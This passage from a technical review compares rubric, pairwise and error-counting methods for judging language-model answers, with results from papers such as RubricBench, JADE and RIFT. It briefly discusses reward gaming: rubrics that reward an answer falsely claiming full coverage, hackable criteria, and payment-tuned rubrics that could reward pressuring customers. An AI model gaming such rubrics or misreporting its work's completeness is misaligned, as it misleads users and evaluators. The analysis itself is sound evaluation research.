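Only the first two correlations remained significant after correction for testing seven dimensions. The total score predicted payment less well than either of those two dimensions alone. Increasing the weight of pacing to 40% and dropping memory raised the total's correlation with payment to 0.351.

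Adding uninformative dimensions to a total score weakens its correlation with the outcome, because they increase the total's variance but not its covariance with the outcome. Suppose all dimensions are independent and have equal variance, and two of them each correlate at 0.4 with the outcome. The sum of those two correlates with the outcome at 0.8/√2 ≈ 0.57. Adding five dimensions unrelated to the outcome lowers this to 0.8/√7 ≈ 0.30.

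Judges can agree closely on such a total, which shows that they respond to the same features of an answer, but those features may not matter. Two careful judges would probably agree on whether a salesperson remembered what the customer had said, yet in this sample remembering had almost no connection with payment. Chen, Liu and colleagues did not measure agreement between judges, but JudgmentBench did. Where several lawyers scored the same answer, their rubric scores agreed moderately (a coefficient of 0.442), but rubric scores as a whole barely followed the intended ranking.

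The matchmaking evidence is thin. Nobody tested whether the gap between the total and its best dimensions was larger than chance would produce. The judge also read the customers' replies, so an eager customer may have made the salesperson's pacing look good. An earlier pilot of 14 conversations had suggested that higher scores went with fewer sales, largely because it mixed human agents with AI agents that scored well and sold nothing. Payment is also only a proxy for a good outcome. Half of the successful conversations that the platform used as examples to follow showed a breakdown of trust after the purchase, so a rubric tuned to payment could reward pressuring customers.

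Most developers have no outcome data. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a model from exam design to estimate each criterion's difficulty and its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of meeting the criterion rises with quality. They then estimate quality from the pattern of verdicts instead of adding up assigned points. The method assumes that all the criteria reflect one shared quality, and it cannot establish whether that quality is the one that matters to the customer.

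### Pairwise comparison as a procedure

Judges comparing two answers tend to favour one for its position, so a careful user asks twice, with the order reversed. A Bradley–Terry model then converts the wins into a strength for each answer, such that

probability that A beats B = e^a ÷ (e^a + e^b)

where a and b are the strengths. A lead of 0.7 corresponds to winning about 67% of the time.

Comparing every pair of eight answers takes 28 judgments, or 56 if each pair is judged in both orders. Checking the eight answers against an 11-item rubric, one criterion at a time, takes 88. With 50 answers, comparing every pair in both orders takes 2,450 judgments, while the rubric takes 550. Large evaluations therefore compare only a sample of the pairs.

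A direct comparison shows only which answer the judge prefers. If both answers are dangerous, one still wins, and the verdict does not show a developer what to fix. Judges may also choose based on appearance. Yang and colleagues tried to predict preferences from surface features alone, such as word count, readability and the number of headings. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini's preferences and 0.67 for the lawyers' preferences.

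### Counting what is wrong

Some tasks have so many acceptable results that nobody can list what a good one must contain. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026) study virtual try-on, where a model generates a picture of a customer wearing a garment. The fabric may drape in many acceptable ways, but a wrong sleeve length or an altered face is clearly an error. They recommend counting errors when many outputs are valid, quality means the absence of errors, and the errors are of known kinds that a judge can locate.

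In Implicit Error Counting, the judge looks for faults along five axes: the garment's fit and placement, its colour and pattern, realism, lighting, and whether the person and background are unchanged. It counts the faults internally and returns a score from 0 to 1 for each axis, with a short summary. Each fault lowers the score, and a catastrophic one, such as the wrong type of garment, pushes the score towards zero. The reward is the average of the five scores, rescaled within each group of images so that hard and easy prompts count equally.

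Asking the judge to list every error worked badly. It could report no errors in one image and seventeen in a nearly identical one, and training on those counts gave no improvement.

| Training reward | Errors, garment photographed flat | Errors, garment worn by a model |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 6.02 | 5.49 |
| Rubric | 5.60 | 5.53 |
| One overall score | 5.37 | 5.28 |
| Explicit error list | 6.03 | 5.72 |
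| Implicit Error Counting | 5.31 | 5.20 |

A stronger judge, GPT-5, counted the errors and weighted them by severity. A plain overall score achieved at least three quarters of error counting's advantage over rubrics, so most of the benefit came from dropping the rubric. The comparison also put rubrics at a disadvantage, because a language model had to write them without a reference answer. The main measure is itself an error count, though the overall score, rubric and implicit methods ranked in the same order under a judge from another model family. People have not rated the trained model's images on any scale.

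Implicit Error Counting used 12 judge calls for a group of 12 images. The rubric method used 24, but would have needed only 13 if it had written the rubric once per prompt. A more serious problem with Implicit Error Counting is that the judge does not output its error count, so nobody can audit it. The method may also transfer poorly to text, where a blank answer contains no false statements, so omissions would have to count as errors. Identifying omissions requires specifying what the answer should have contained, which again means using a list of criteria.

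### Fixed skills and checks on each claim

*JADE* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps part of the rubric fixed and writes the rest after reading the answer. It evaluates business research reports, for example on finding certified suppliers of steel tumblers with cheap shipping to the United States. Experts first spent less than 15 person-days writing 17 reusable "skills", each a set of checkpoints for one kind of requirement. Each new question activates about five skills, and a language model adapts their checkpoints into a checklist.

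A language model then reads the report and writes further checks on its factual claims and reasoning. A second system looks up the factual claims on the web. If a claim fails, every judgment that depends on it scores zero. One report used the wrong rate to convert a price range from Canadian to US dollars, so its argument about pricing scored zero. The final score is the reasoning score multiplied by the average reliability of the factual claims.

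On 180 reports, JADE's scores correlated with experts' at 0.858, compared with 0.667 for a judge giving a plain overall score. A generated checklist alone raised the plain judge's correlation to 0.769, adding the experts' skills raised it to 0.844, and the report-specific layer added the rest. JADE uses 19.6 model calls and costs about $0.126 per report, while the plain judge costs roughly a cent or less. Leaving out the web checks cuts the cost to $0.057 and the correlation only to 0.844, so they are poor value for ranking reports alone. But they also identify false claims, which the correlation doesn't measure.

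JADE does badly where an answer must contain particular facts. On 474 HealthBench cases, its scores correlated at only 0.228 with scores from the physicians' own checklists, even though a model had summarised JADE's medical skills from those checklists. Removing the 20% of cases that fitted worst raised the correlation to 0.530, but those cases typically required exact doses or guideline grades, so the higher figure is little reassurance when the dose matters. As with other gates, one mistake by the web checker can wipe out credit for sound reasoning. The factual score averages only over claims that the report makes, so a vague report risks fewer errors.

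### When criteria do not help the judge

All these methods need a judge that can follow its instructions. A survey by Chen, Han and colleagues reports that Wei and colleagues (2025) found that rubrics helped language models that could reason from criteria, but not more basic pre-trained models, which responded only to the surface of the text. The survey gives no figures or threshold for this ability, so a developer has to test the intended judge with and without the rubric.

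Even a capable judge may gain little from a rubric. The survey also reports that Jayarao and colleagues (2026) found only a marginal improvement from rubric guidance, which used more than eight times as much computation, while models that reason before answering were about 10 percentage points more accurate than models that do not. The eightfold figure needs checking against the original paper, since it may refer to adding worked examples to the prompt. An increase that large is plausible for rubrics, though, because judging 11 criteria separately takes 11 requests, while an overall rating takes one. If there is room for only one improvement, using a reasoning judge is the better choice.

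### Matching the method to the task

| Method | Features of a task that speak for it | Features that speak against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | People can state the requirements in advance; answers differ in which ones they meet; someone must be able to check the score | Nearly all answers meet the same criteria; quality depends on how the parts fit together |
| Pairwise comparison | Experts recognise quality more easily than they can define it; a ranking is enough | Answers differ greatly in length; the user needs a minimum standard or a diagnosis |
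| Error counting | Many results are acceptable; faults are visible and of known kinds | Omissions matter most; someone must audit the count |
| Fixed skills with claim checks | Long reports with claims that a search can verify; many tasks in one field | Answers must contain exact facts that general skills do not list; cost per answer must be low |

Many tasks have features from more than one row. In the haemophilia case, a criterion suits the call for help well because a doctor can state that requirement in advance. Whether the rest of the answer is short and clear enough to use at the bedside is easier to judge by comparison. A judge can also use the rubric while comparing two answers, but *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* reports that this only matched ordinary rubric scoring on US law exams.

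## Writing a rubric with a language model

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a study of software that drafts medical notes, puts the cost of a clinician's rubric at $29.50, for about 18 minutes of work. A rubric from OpenAI's o3 model cost about two cents. With a price difference that large, developers will use generated rubrics even where they are noticeably worse, so it matters how much worse they are and what improves them.

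### What the writing model works from

The simplest method is to give the model only the question and some instructions. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) tell the model to act as a physician, write criteria for desirable and harmful behaviour, and assign points to each. Such a prompt doesn't show what a good answer contains, so the criteria depend on what the model already knows.

Some of that information can come from answers. Gunjal and colleagues' experiment used rubrics generated from reference answers. A model can also compare a good answer with a bad one, or two strong answers as in *Chasing the Tail*, and turn the differences into criteria. But a requirement that none of the sample answers meets may never become a criterion.

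Another method is to look up similar questions for which experts have already written rubrics, and put those questions and rubrics in the prompt as examples.

Developers can also train a model to write rubrics. Most such generators learn from preferences between answers. In *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, the generator earns a reward of 1 if its criteria lead a small, fixed judge to rank a pair of answers correctly, and 0 otherwise.

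### Pairs in which the worse answer looks better

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, compared generated and human-written rubrics on 1,147 pairs of answers. The pairs came from existing collections in which people had marked the better answer, and covered chat, coding, science, instruction following and safety. The team kept a pair if it met at least one of three conditions:

- the instruction was complicated or had unstated requirements, as when a request to explain blockchain to grandparents implies avoiding jargon
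- the worse answer looked better, because it was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone
- judging the pair required checking the reasoning as well as the final answer

Two annotators then independently wrote yes-or-no criteria from the instruction alone, so they could not fit the criteria to the winning answer. A senior reviewer merged their lists. Most of the finished rubrics have four to six criteria.

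Each judge picked the better answer without a rubric, with a rubric it had generated, and with the human-written one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | No rubric | Generated rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
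| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro each gained about 3 points from rubrics they wrote themselves and a further 22 to 28 points from human-written rubrics. The gap between the two kinds of rubric was not clearly smaller for stronger judges.

More computation did not help either. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at around 57%. Repeated rounds of refinement moved Gemini 3 Flash from 58.0% to 58.6% and then to 58.2%. But its accuracy rose to 75.4% with two criteria drawn at random from the human-written rubrics, and to 85.3% with eight. The method that scored 58.0% writes about 15 criteria per question, so the generated rubrics must lack something important.

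The team also found that five generation methods recovered between 26.3% and 53.8% of the human criteria. The best method, CheckEval, starts from broad criteria that people chose.

Judges do misapply sound criteria, which is partly why their accuracy stops at around 85% even with human-written rubrics. To separate that problem from the quality of the rubrics, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues had two human annotators judge 100 of the pairs. The annotators were right 92.0% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61.0% with Gemini-generated ones. Gemini's own accuracy on these pairs fell from 83.0% to 54.0%. The sample is small, but the annotators' 31-point drop is far too large to be chance. The annotators had to follow the rubric they received, so the 61.0% reflects the generated criteria and is weak evidence of how well people would judge unaided.

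### An impossible request

One instruction in *RubricBench* asks for Java code that converts SQL database queries into queries for MongoDB, a different kind of database, and handles "all the cases". Covering every case is unrealistic, and the human-written rubric requires the answer to state this, define which cases it supports, and provide code for them. The generated rubric treats "all the cases" as a requirement. It also requires a particular parsing library and design pattern, neither of which the user mentioned.

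One of the two answers is a partial converter that uses simple text matching and is falsely presented as complete. The other explains that full coverage isn't feasible and gives working code for a limited set of queries. The human-written rubric favours the second, honest answer. With the generated rubric, the judge rejected that answer as incomplete and accepted the first.

The error was partly the judge's. Under a strict reading of the generated rubric, the text-matching converter should have failed too, because it doesn't handle all the cases or use the parsing library. A stricter judge might have called a tie, but no criterion in the rubric gives credit for disclosing an answer's limits. A policy trained on rubrics like this one would get more reward for claiming full coverage than for being truthful about its limits.

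In a second, less clear-cut example, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. If this is a single deposit with annual compounding, it grows to about 291,000 at 3% and about 519,000 at 5%. The human-written rubric requires asking for the rate rather than guessing it. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so it rewards assuming 3% and penalises asking. Human-written criteria are a better standard than generated ones, but they are not always right. An answer that showed the result at two stated rates might serve the user better than a bare question, and the human-written rubric would mark it down.

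### How much of the gap would remain elsewhere

Without a rubric, two of the judges did worse than guessing, because the team had selected pairs that mislead judges. Judges do better on ordinary pairs, which leaves less room for a rubric to help, so the gap of 22 to 28 points may not hold there. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) studied search in the Chinese AI assistant Yuanbao, using 2,000 pairs of result sets. Its judge agreed with people 68.7% of the time without a rubric and 79.3% with one. Removing the negative criteria lowered agreement by 6.5 points, while generating the rubric with one model instead of several lowered it by only 1.6. The study did not test human-written rubrics, so it does not show how much better they would have been.

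Generated rubrics did much worse than human-written ones on the safety pairs in *RubricBench*, but these pairs account for little of the overall gap. With generated rubrics, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly on only 25.3% of the safety pairs, because the rubrics tended to reward doing what the user asked even when the right answer was to refuse. Human-written rubrics raised this to 91.3%. Safety pairs make up only 7% of the benchmark, so they contribute about 4.6 points of the 27-point overall gap, while chat and coding together contribute about 17.

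The figures for recovered criteria need more caution because the paper's matching rule is strict. Two criteria match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same answers. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched no human criterion, a share the paper calls the "hallucination rate". Under this rule, a correct criterion that is slightly broader than the human one counts as a hallucination, as does a sensible requirement that the annotators left out.

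The paper's data suggest that most unmatched criteria were not invented. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was to the user's request, from 1 (irrelevant or invented) to 5. It gave the lowest rating to 17.9% of the generated criteria and 10.1% of the human ones. The average ratings were close, at 3.68 for the generated criteria and 3.83 for the human ones.

Matching scores also depend on how a match is defined. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price et al., 2026) scored how well generated rubrics matched physicians' rubrics on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was about 0.5 when a model rated similarity of meaning, and as low as 0.1 when one criterion had to logically entail the other. The accuracy results don't depend on any matching rule, so they are better evidence for the gap.

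### Rubrics that do more harm than good

On RubricBench, generated rubrics raised every judge's accuracy at least slightly. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that generated rubrics can also lower accuracy. The study used 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers from JudgeBench, a set of hard questions in reasoning, mathematics, coding and general knowledge. It also used PPE, a collection of about 10,200 human preferences from public chatbot comparisons.

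| Rubric | GPT-4o on JudgeBench | GPT-4o on PPE | Llama 3.1 405B on JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B on PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Generated from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Generated with sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Decomposed and filtered | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Rubrics written from the prompt alone lowered the judge's accuracy by 10 to 16 points. Adding sample answers recovered most of the loss, but in three of the four columns the judge was still slightly more accurate with no rubric. If ties counted as errors, they may explain some of the loss, because two answers from the same model will often meet the same generic criteria.

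Recursive Rubric Decomposition starts with a model that reads the prompt and eight sample answers and proposes criteria. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. The procedure then drops criteria that overlap with others or that favour answers from a weak model (Llama 3 8B) over those from a stronger one (GPT-4o). It stops after 15 rejected proposals. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

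The mathematical motivation treats each criterion as a weak vote for one of the two answers. Let μ be the criteria's edges, meaning how strongly each one tends to favour the better answer, let Σ be the covariance of their errors, and let w be their weights. Under assumptions about the size of the errors, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most

exp(−½ · (wᵀμ)² ÷ (wᵀΣw))

so a good rubric has a large ratio (wᵀμ)² ÷ (wᵀΣw). Suppose k criteria have equal weights, the same edge μ and the same error variance σ², and each pair of errors has correlation ρ. The ratio becomes

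(μ²/σ²) · k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If the criteria's errors are independent, going from 7 criteria to 20 nearly triples the rubric's squared signal-to-noise ratio. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the same step raises the ratio only from 1.75 to 1.90 times that of a single criterion (μ²/σ²), and adding more criteria can never raise it past 2 times. Longer rubrics therefore help only if the new criteria add new information. The method also gives less weight to criteria that tend to agree with each other, which it can estimate without knowing the right answers. With GPT-4o on JudgeBench, this weighting scored 3.3 points higher than equal weights.

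The derivation assumes that every criterion has a positive edge, but a generated criterion may not have one. A rough test is to check whether a strong model does better than a weak one on the criterion. This test would also remove a valid criterion on which the weak model happens to do better, such as brevity.

Much of GPT-4o's improvement came from using Gemini 2.5 Pro to write four of the eight sample answers. When GPT-4o wrote all eight, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 73.3% to 62.3%, which was still 6.7 points higher than with no rubric. Shen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o benefits from seeing a different style of reasoning. A simpler explanation is that Gemini 2.5 Pro is the stronger model and more often had the right answer, which GPT-4o could build into the criteria.

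### Consistency within one model

A model can apply its own rubrics consistently even when the rubrics are poor. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) tested this in *Learning to Judge* with a procedure called GER-Eval. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, wrote criteria for four datasets of dialogue, instructions and summaries. Each model then scored texts against its own criteria, once with worked examples in the prompt and once without.

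The two sets of scores usually correlated well, at 0.82 to 0.89 for GPT-4o on three of the four datasets. Exact agreement varied more, from 41% to 92% across models and datasets. Siro and colleagues report only limited agreement between models, with GPT-4o's rubrics transferring better than those of open models such as Llama. If two laboratories generate rubrics with different models, their scores may not be comparable, even if each laboratory's own scores are stable.

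How closely the models' scores matched people's also depended on the subject. When the models used human-written criteria, the correlation was 0.8 to 0.9 for dialogue and instructions, about 0.5 for news summaries, and less than 0.3 for summaries of biomedical papers. The models judged clarity and engagement much better than factual accuracy. Giving them examples of good and bad outputs raised the share of Llama's criteria that corresponded to human ones from 73% to 94%, but lowered GPT-4o's from 86% to 68%. All five models date from 2024, so the size of these effects may have changed.

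### Learning from rubrics for similar questions

In Dhole and Agichtein's retrieval method, Qwen3-14B writes a rubric for a new question after being shown the physicians' rubrics for the 20 most similar HealthBench questions. They tested the method on 300 other HealthBench questions. A judge scored a physician's answer to each question with the generated rubric and again with the physicians' rubric, and they measured the correlation between the two sets of scores.

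| Method | Correlation with scores from physicians' rubrics | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.426 | −0.035 |
| Random examples | 0.466 | 0.397 |
| Similar examples | 0.495 | 0.374 |
| Similar examples, no reasoning before writing | 0.545 | 0.408 |
| Physicians' rubrics | 1 | 0.366 |

RubricRAG's total improvement was from 0.426 to 0.545. Giving the model random examples added 0.040, choosing similar ones instead added another 0.029, and turning off the model's reasoning added 0.050. Nobody tested random examples without reasoning, so retrieval may account for less of the improvement than the name RubricRAG suggests.

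The average scores show a more basic fault in the rubrics generated without examples, which can penalise good behaviour. These rubrics gave physicians' answers an average score below zero. One of them is for a woman in labour at a rural health post who asks what to do if there are complications. It has five positive criteria worth 17 points in total and five negative criteria worth −17, but all five negative criteria describe good behaviour. For example, it gives −4 to an answer that "does not downplay the urgency of complications". Under HealthBench's scoring rule, a perfect answer therefore scores (17 − 17)/17 = 0, while an answer that meets the positive criteria but shows none of those five good behaviours scores 17/17 = 1.

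The paper criticises this rubric for being generic, but the reversed signs are a worse fault. Examples seem to teach the model the sign convention, since even random ones brought the average close to the physicians', but they do not remove the error completely. The rubric that RubricRAG wrote for the same question still deducts 10 points for avoiding unsafe interventions, so a perfect answer would score 47/57, or 0.82. A developer can catch this kind of fault by scoring an answer known to be good.

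Retrieval reduced the share of physicians' criteria with no close counterpart from 56% to 41%. It also produced more overlapping criteria, such as one that rewards advising a transfer to hospital and another that penalises failing to advise it. It works only where experts have already written rubrics for similar questions.

### Training a generator on its own consensus

*GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write rubrics without using expert rubrics for the training questions. The model is first trained on about 207,000 examples of generated rubrics. It then writes eight rubrics for each question. Another language model, whose weights stay fixed, writes one answer to satisfy each rubric and scores every answer against all eight. A rubric's main reward is the share of available points that its answer earns, averaged across the eight rubrics.

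Suppose a narrow rubric leads to an answer that earns 100% of the points on that rubric but only 30% on each of the seven other rubrics. The narrow rubric's reward is the average, (1 + 7 × 0.3)/8 = 0.39. A broader rubric whose answer earns 90% on its own criteria and 70% on each of the others receives (0.9 + 7 × 0.7)/8 = 0.73. The reward also includes smaller terms that favour criteria that separate the answers and penalise criteria that duplicate one another.

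The test used 700 questions in health, finance, law and research, with answers from eight models. Chen, Li and colleagues ranked the answers to each question by the generated rubric and by the experts' rubric, then correlated the two rankings. The average correlation was 0.457 for the 14-billion-parameter generator, compared with 0.434 for GPT-5.2 and 0.406 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same generator scored 0.160 before any training and 0.383 before the consensus stage.

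That is a large improvement for a small model but only a slight lead over GPT-5.2. The rubrics are also about twice as long (1,266 tokens against 647), and longer rubrics can separate more answers, so some of the lead may come from length. Agreement is also weaker where it would be most useful, among the three answers that experts' rubrics ranked highest. The best GenRubric model's correlation there was 0.209.

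If all eight rubrics omit a requirement, their consensus cannot reveal it. For the SQL request, if every rubric required a converter for all the cases, each rubric would earn a high reward from answers that claimed to provide one.

### Agreement with physicians, and among them

Human-written rubrics differ from one another, so a model's rubric can't be expected to match any one of them perfectly. Shah and colleagues compared o3's rubrics with a more realistic standard, the agreement between two clinicians. They collected 823 segments of medical consultations, and two clinicians wrote a rubric for each. The team accepted a clinician's rubric only if it scored the note its author liked best above the one its author liked least. Only 3,060 of 5,797 rubrics passed, so experts often fail to write down what they prefer. The o3 rubrics, one per segment, were neither checked this way nor refined.

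Seven successive versions of the software then produced ten notes per segment, and each rubric ranked them. Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Software versions | Two clinicians' rubrics | Clinician's and o3's rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| First four | 0.47–0.57 | 0.34–0.44 |
| Last three | 0.38–0.43 | 0.42–0.46 |

In the later versions, o3's rubrics agreed with a clinician's as well as another clinician's did. About two thirds of the change from earlier versions came from the clinicians' rubrics agreeing less with each other. The notes had improved so much that the median score was about 95%, so they differed little in quality. Shah and colleagues attribute the rest of the change to improvements in the generated rubrics. But o3 wrote only 823 rubrics, one for each segment, so the rubrics apparently did not change between versions. The newer notes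 must have differed in ways that o3's criteria happened to capture.

Both kinds of rubric also had to include one criterion on completeness and one on avoiding repetition, which would raise agreement whoever wrote the rest. The task was also narrow, since the rubrics assessed only whether a note recorded the consultation faithfully, with the transcript available, not whether the medical decisions were right. A model has much less to guess in such a task than in answering a patient's question. The company that makes the software funded the study.

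### Newer models

In a test from October 2026, Skalnes and colleagues examined what happens to an answer when it is improved according to a generated rubric. Anthropic's Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B wrote rubrics for 105 HealthBench questions. GPT-5.6 Terra answered the questions and then edited each answer, as lightly as possible, to meet every generated criterion. The original answers had missed some of the physicians' criteria, and a judge checked how many of these the edited answers met.

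With Opus 5's rubrics, the edits gained a net 11% of the missed criteria. With the other two models' rubrics, the gain was indistinguishable from zero. When GPT-5.6 Terra instead edited its answers to fail every generated criterion, the answers no longer met 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria they had met before. The generated rubrics could therefore help detect a serious decline in quality, but they gave little guidance on improving a good answer. The usual measures did not show this difference, and all three models got middling results on them.

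Detecting the decline is the easier test, because an answer that fails every item on a sensible list has probably lost most of its content. Editing an answer to change one criterion at a time is more informative. For 82% to 87% of the generated criteria that an answer initially failed, editing the answer to meet the criterion made no difference to the physicians' criteria. The share was 47% to 57% when the edit made an answer fail a criterion it had initially met.

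These results seem to conflict with Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, in which training on generated rubrics raised HealthBench scores, but the policies were very different. A 7-billion-parameter model probably misses many of the basic points in generated rubrics, while GPT-5.6 Terra already covers them, and the points it still misses are more specific to the case. Generated rubrics may therefore be useful for training weak models but of little use for strong ones. However, when Skalnes and colleagues repeated the test with answers from other models, they did not find the same asymmetry in those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20.

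## Testing a rubric for defects before use

Generated rubrics omit much of what an expert would ask for, and physicians' rubrics also have faults. Comparing a generated rubric with an expert's would reveal many of its gaps, but a developer who pays for the expert's rubric no longer needs the generated one. A developer can audit a rubric more cheaply by checking its criteria for known defects, trying to write a bad answer that satisfies them all, and then fixing whatever allowed that answer to pass.

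### Reading the criteria

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) lists defects to look for in a rubric. Three experts critiqued rubrics from five collections, two written by people and three generated. GPT-5.2 grouped the first critiques into candidate defects. The experts then applied and revised the list over four rounds, covering 85 rubrics, until they found no new defects in new rubrics.

The latest version lists nine defects in two groups. Reliability defects make two judges likely to reach different verdicts on the same answer. Content validity defects make the rubric measure something other than what the task needs. An earlier version had eight defects and a third group, consequential validity, for rubrics whose scores would be easy to game or of little use. The revision moved hackable and redundant criteria into content validity, split "misaligned or rigid" into two defects, added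 badly set weights, and dropped low-signal rubrics. Low signal is still worth checking because a policy can't learn from a criterion that every answer meets.

Most of the faulty examples below are adapted from the paper's own.

| Defect | Faulty example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective: no standard for a matter of taste | "The summary is clear and sufficiently detailed" | "States the study's main result in the first sentence" |
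| Ungrounded: a factual check with nothing to check against | "The invoice totals are correct" | List the correct totals in the criterion |
| Non-atomic: several requirements in one item | "Is accurate, concise and well cited" | Score the three requirements separately |
| Missing: no criterion for a requirement of the task | The task asks for a subject line, but the rubric covers only tone and grammar | Add "has a subject line" |
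| Rigid: stricter than the task | "Reads the data file with the pandas library", when any library would do | "Handles commas inside quotation marks" |
| Redundant: one requirement scored twice | "Gives the maximum daily dose" and "says how much a patient may take per day" | Keep one |
| Hackable: rewards a superficial feature | "Lists at least ten advantages" | One point for each distinct advantage, up to three, that meets a need the user stated |
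| Misaligned: tests the wrong thing | "Includes five academic citations", for a haiku | "Has three lines" |
| Miscalibrated weighting: minor points outweigh the main one | In a decision memo, 15 points for the filename, headings and one figure, and 1 for the recommendation | Give the recommendation the most weight |
| Low-signal (earlier version only): good and bad answers score alike | "Discusses taxes", for a question about a late return | "Gives the deadline for a late return" |

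Annotators applying the eight-defect version agreed on 87% of labels, and they agreed least often on whether a rubric was misaligned or rigid (80%). Cohen's kappa averaged 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample may have been very small, because the percentages for individual defects (80, 86.7 and 93.3) match the pairwise agreement of three people who split on three, two or one of ten rubrics.

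The defects are weakly associated with wrong verdicts. Rubrics had an average of 3.66 defects when the judge using them disagreed with a human preference, compared with 3.15 when the two agreed.

Language models can do part of this reading. On 50 other rubrics, a majority vote over five runs of Gemini 3 Pro detected subjective rubrics with an F1 score of 0.925. F1 combines the share of real defects found with the share of flags that were correct, up to a maximum of 1. But subjective wording affected 53% of the human-written rubrics and 87% of the generated ones in Qi and colleagues' data. If it was as common in the test set as in their data, flagging every rubric would have scored about 0.84. Neither Gemini 3 Pro nor GPT-5.2 correctly identified a single hackable rubric, so a model's failure to flag a rubric is no evidence that the rubric resists exploitation.

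In the latest version of their paper, Qi and colleagues planted known defects in 60 human-written rubrics and computed 17 measures of each rubric, such as how necessary its criteria were and how much they overlapped. A simple classifier using these measures picked the correct defect from eight possibilities 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a language model asked to name the defect directly and 12.5% for guessing. Real rubrics are harder to diagnose because they often have several subtler defects at once.

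Average relevance to the task could mislead a developer who uses it to select rubrics. Merging criteria raised this average, because a bundled criterion touches on more of the task, so the developer will tend to pick rubrics with bundled criteria.

Weights need a separate check, since shifting them changed only one of the 17 measures. In 48 of the human-written rubrics, Qi and colleagues compared each criterion's weight with ratings of how necessary it was. The correlation averaged only 0.195, and in 10 rubrics it was negative, so less necessary criteria tended to earn more points. A quick test is to calculate the score of an answer that fails only the main requirement. For the table's decision memo, an answer that lacks only a recommendation would still score 15/16, or 94%.

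### Defects in published medical rubrics

*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) applied the eight-defect version to three medical benchmarks. The main one was HealthBench Professional, which has 1,135 physician-written criteria for 525 conversations.

| Defect | Flagged by GPT-5.4 | Flagged by most of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned or rigid | 65.4% of criteria | 55.9% |
| Subjective | 40.7% of criteria | 16.4% |
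| Non-atomic | 29.6% of criteria | 11.3% |
| Ungrounded | 23.3% of criteria | 20.6% |
| Missing criteria | 97.7% of conversations | 89.1% |

These rates are rough, because no person checked the labels and the models often flagged different criteria. Kappa between pairs of models averaged 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the defect. The same models agreed far more when they judged whether answers met the criteria, with a kappa of 0.74 to 0.88.

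Some of the flags may also be mistaken. The taxonomy counts a requirement as rigid if it goes beyond what the prompt asks for or reasonably implies, but a physician's criterion often covers something the user did not know to ask about. The flags for missing criteria are more believable, since the benchmark has only about two criteria per conversation.

Dixit and Hosseini then tested whether bundled criteria affect scores. They split each criterion into equally weighted parts and had the same model regrade the same answers. Suppose a criterion is worth 6 points for meeting "at least one of" three requirements. An answer that meets only one earns 6 points before the split and 2 after. If the criterion instead requires "all of" them, an answer that meets two earns 0 points before the split and 4 after.

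Scores changed as expected from this arithmetic. In the affected conversations, splitting "at least one of" lists lowered scores by 8 to 16 points, and splitting "all of" lists raised them by 19 points. Across the whole benchmark, splitting both kinds lowered six models' averages by 0.6 to 2.9 points and did not change their ranking. On MentalHealthBench, where more than half of the "at least one of" lists are penalties, most averages rose slightly. On LiveMedBench, the effects were smaller than one point.

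Dixit and Hosseini advise benchmark authors to score bundled requirements separately. This is good advice for most "all of" lists, but an "at least one of" list may name acceptable alternatives. If either of two drugs would treat a patient, splitting the criterion would give full marks only to an answer that recommends both. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that benchmark authors may have intended the original rule, and they did not ask clinicians which version better reflects answer quality.

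Automatically merging overlapping criteria is risky too. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model merge overlapping criteria and remove conflicting ones. The resulting rubrics were 5 to 15 points less accurate at choosing the better answer on RewardBench-2, a preference benchmark.

### Writing bad answers that pass

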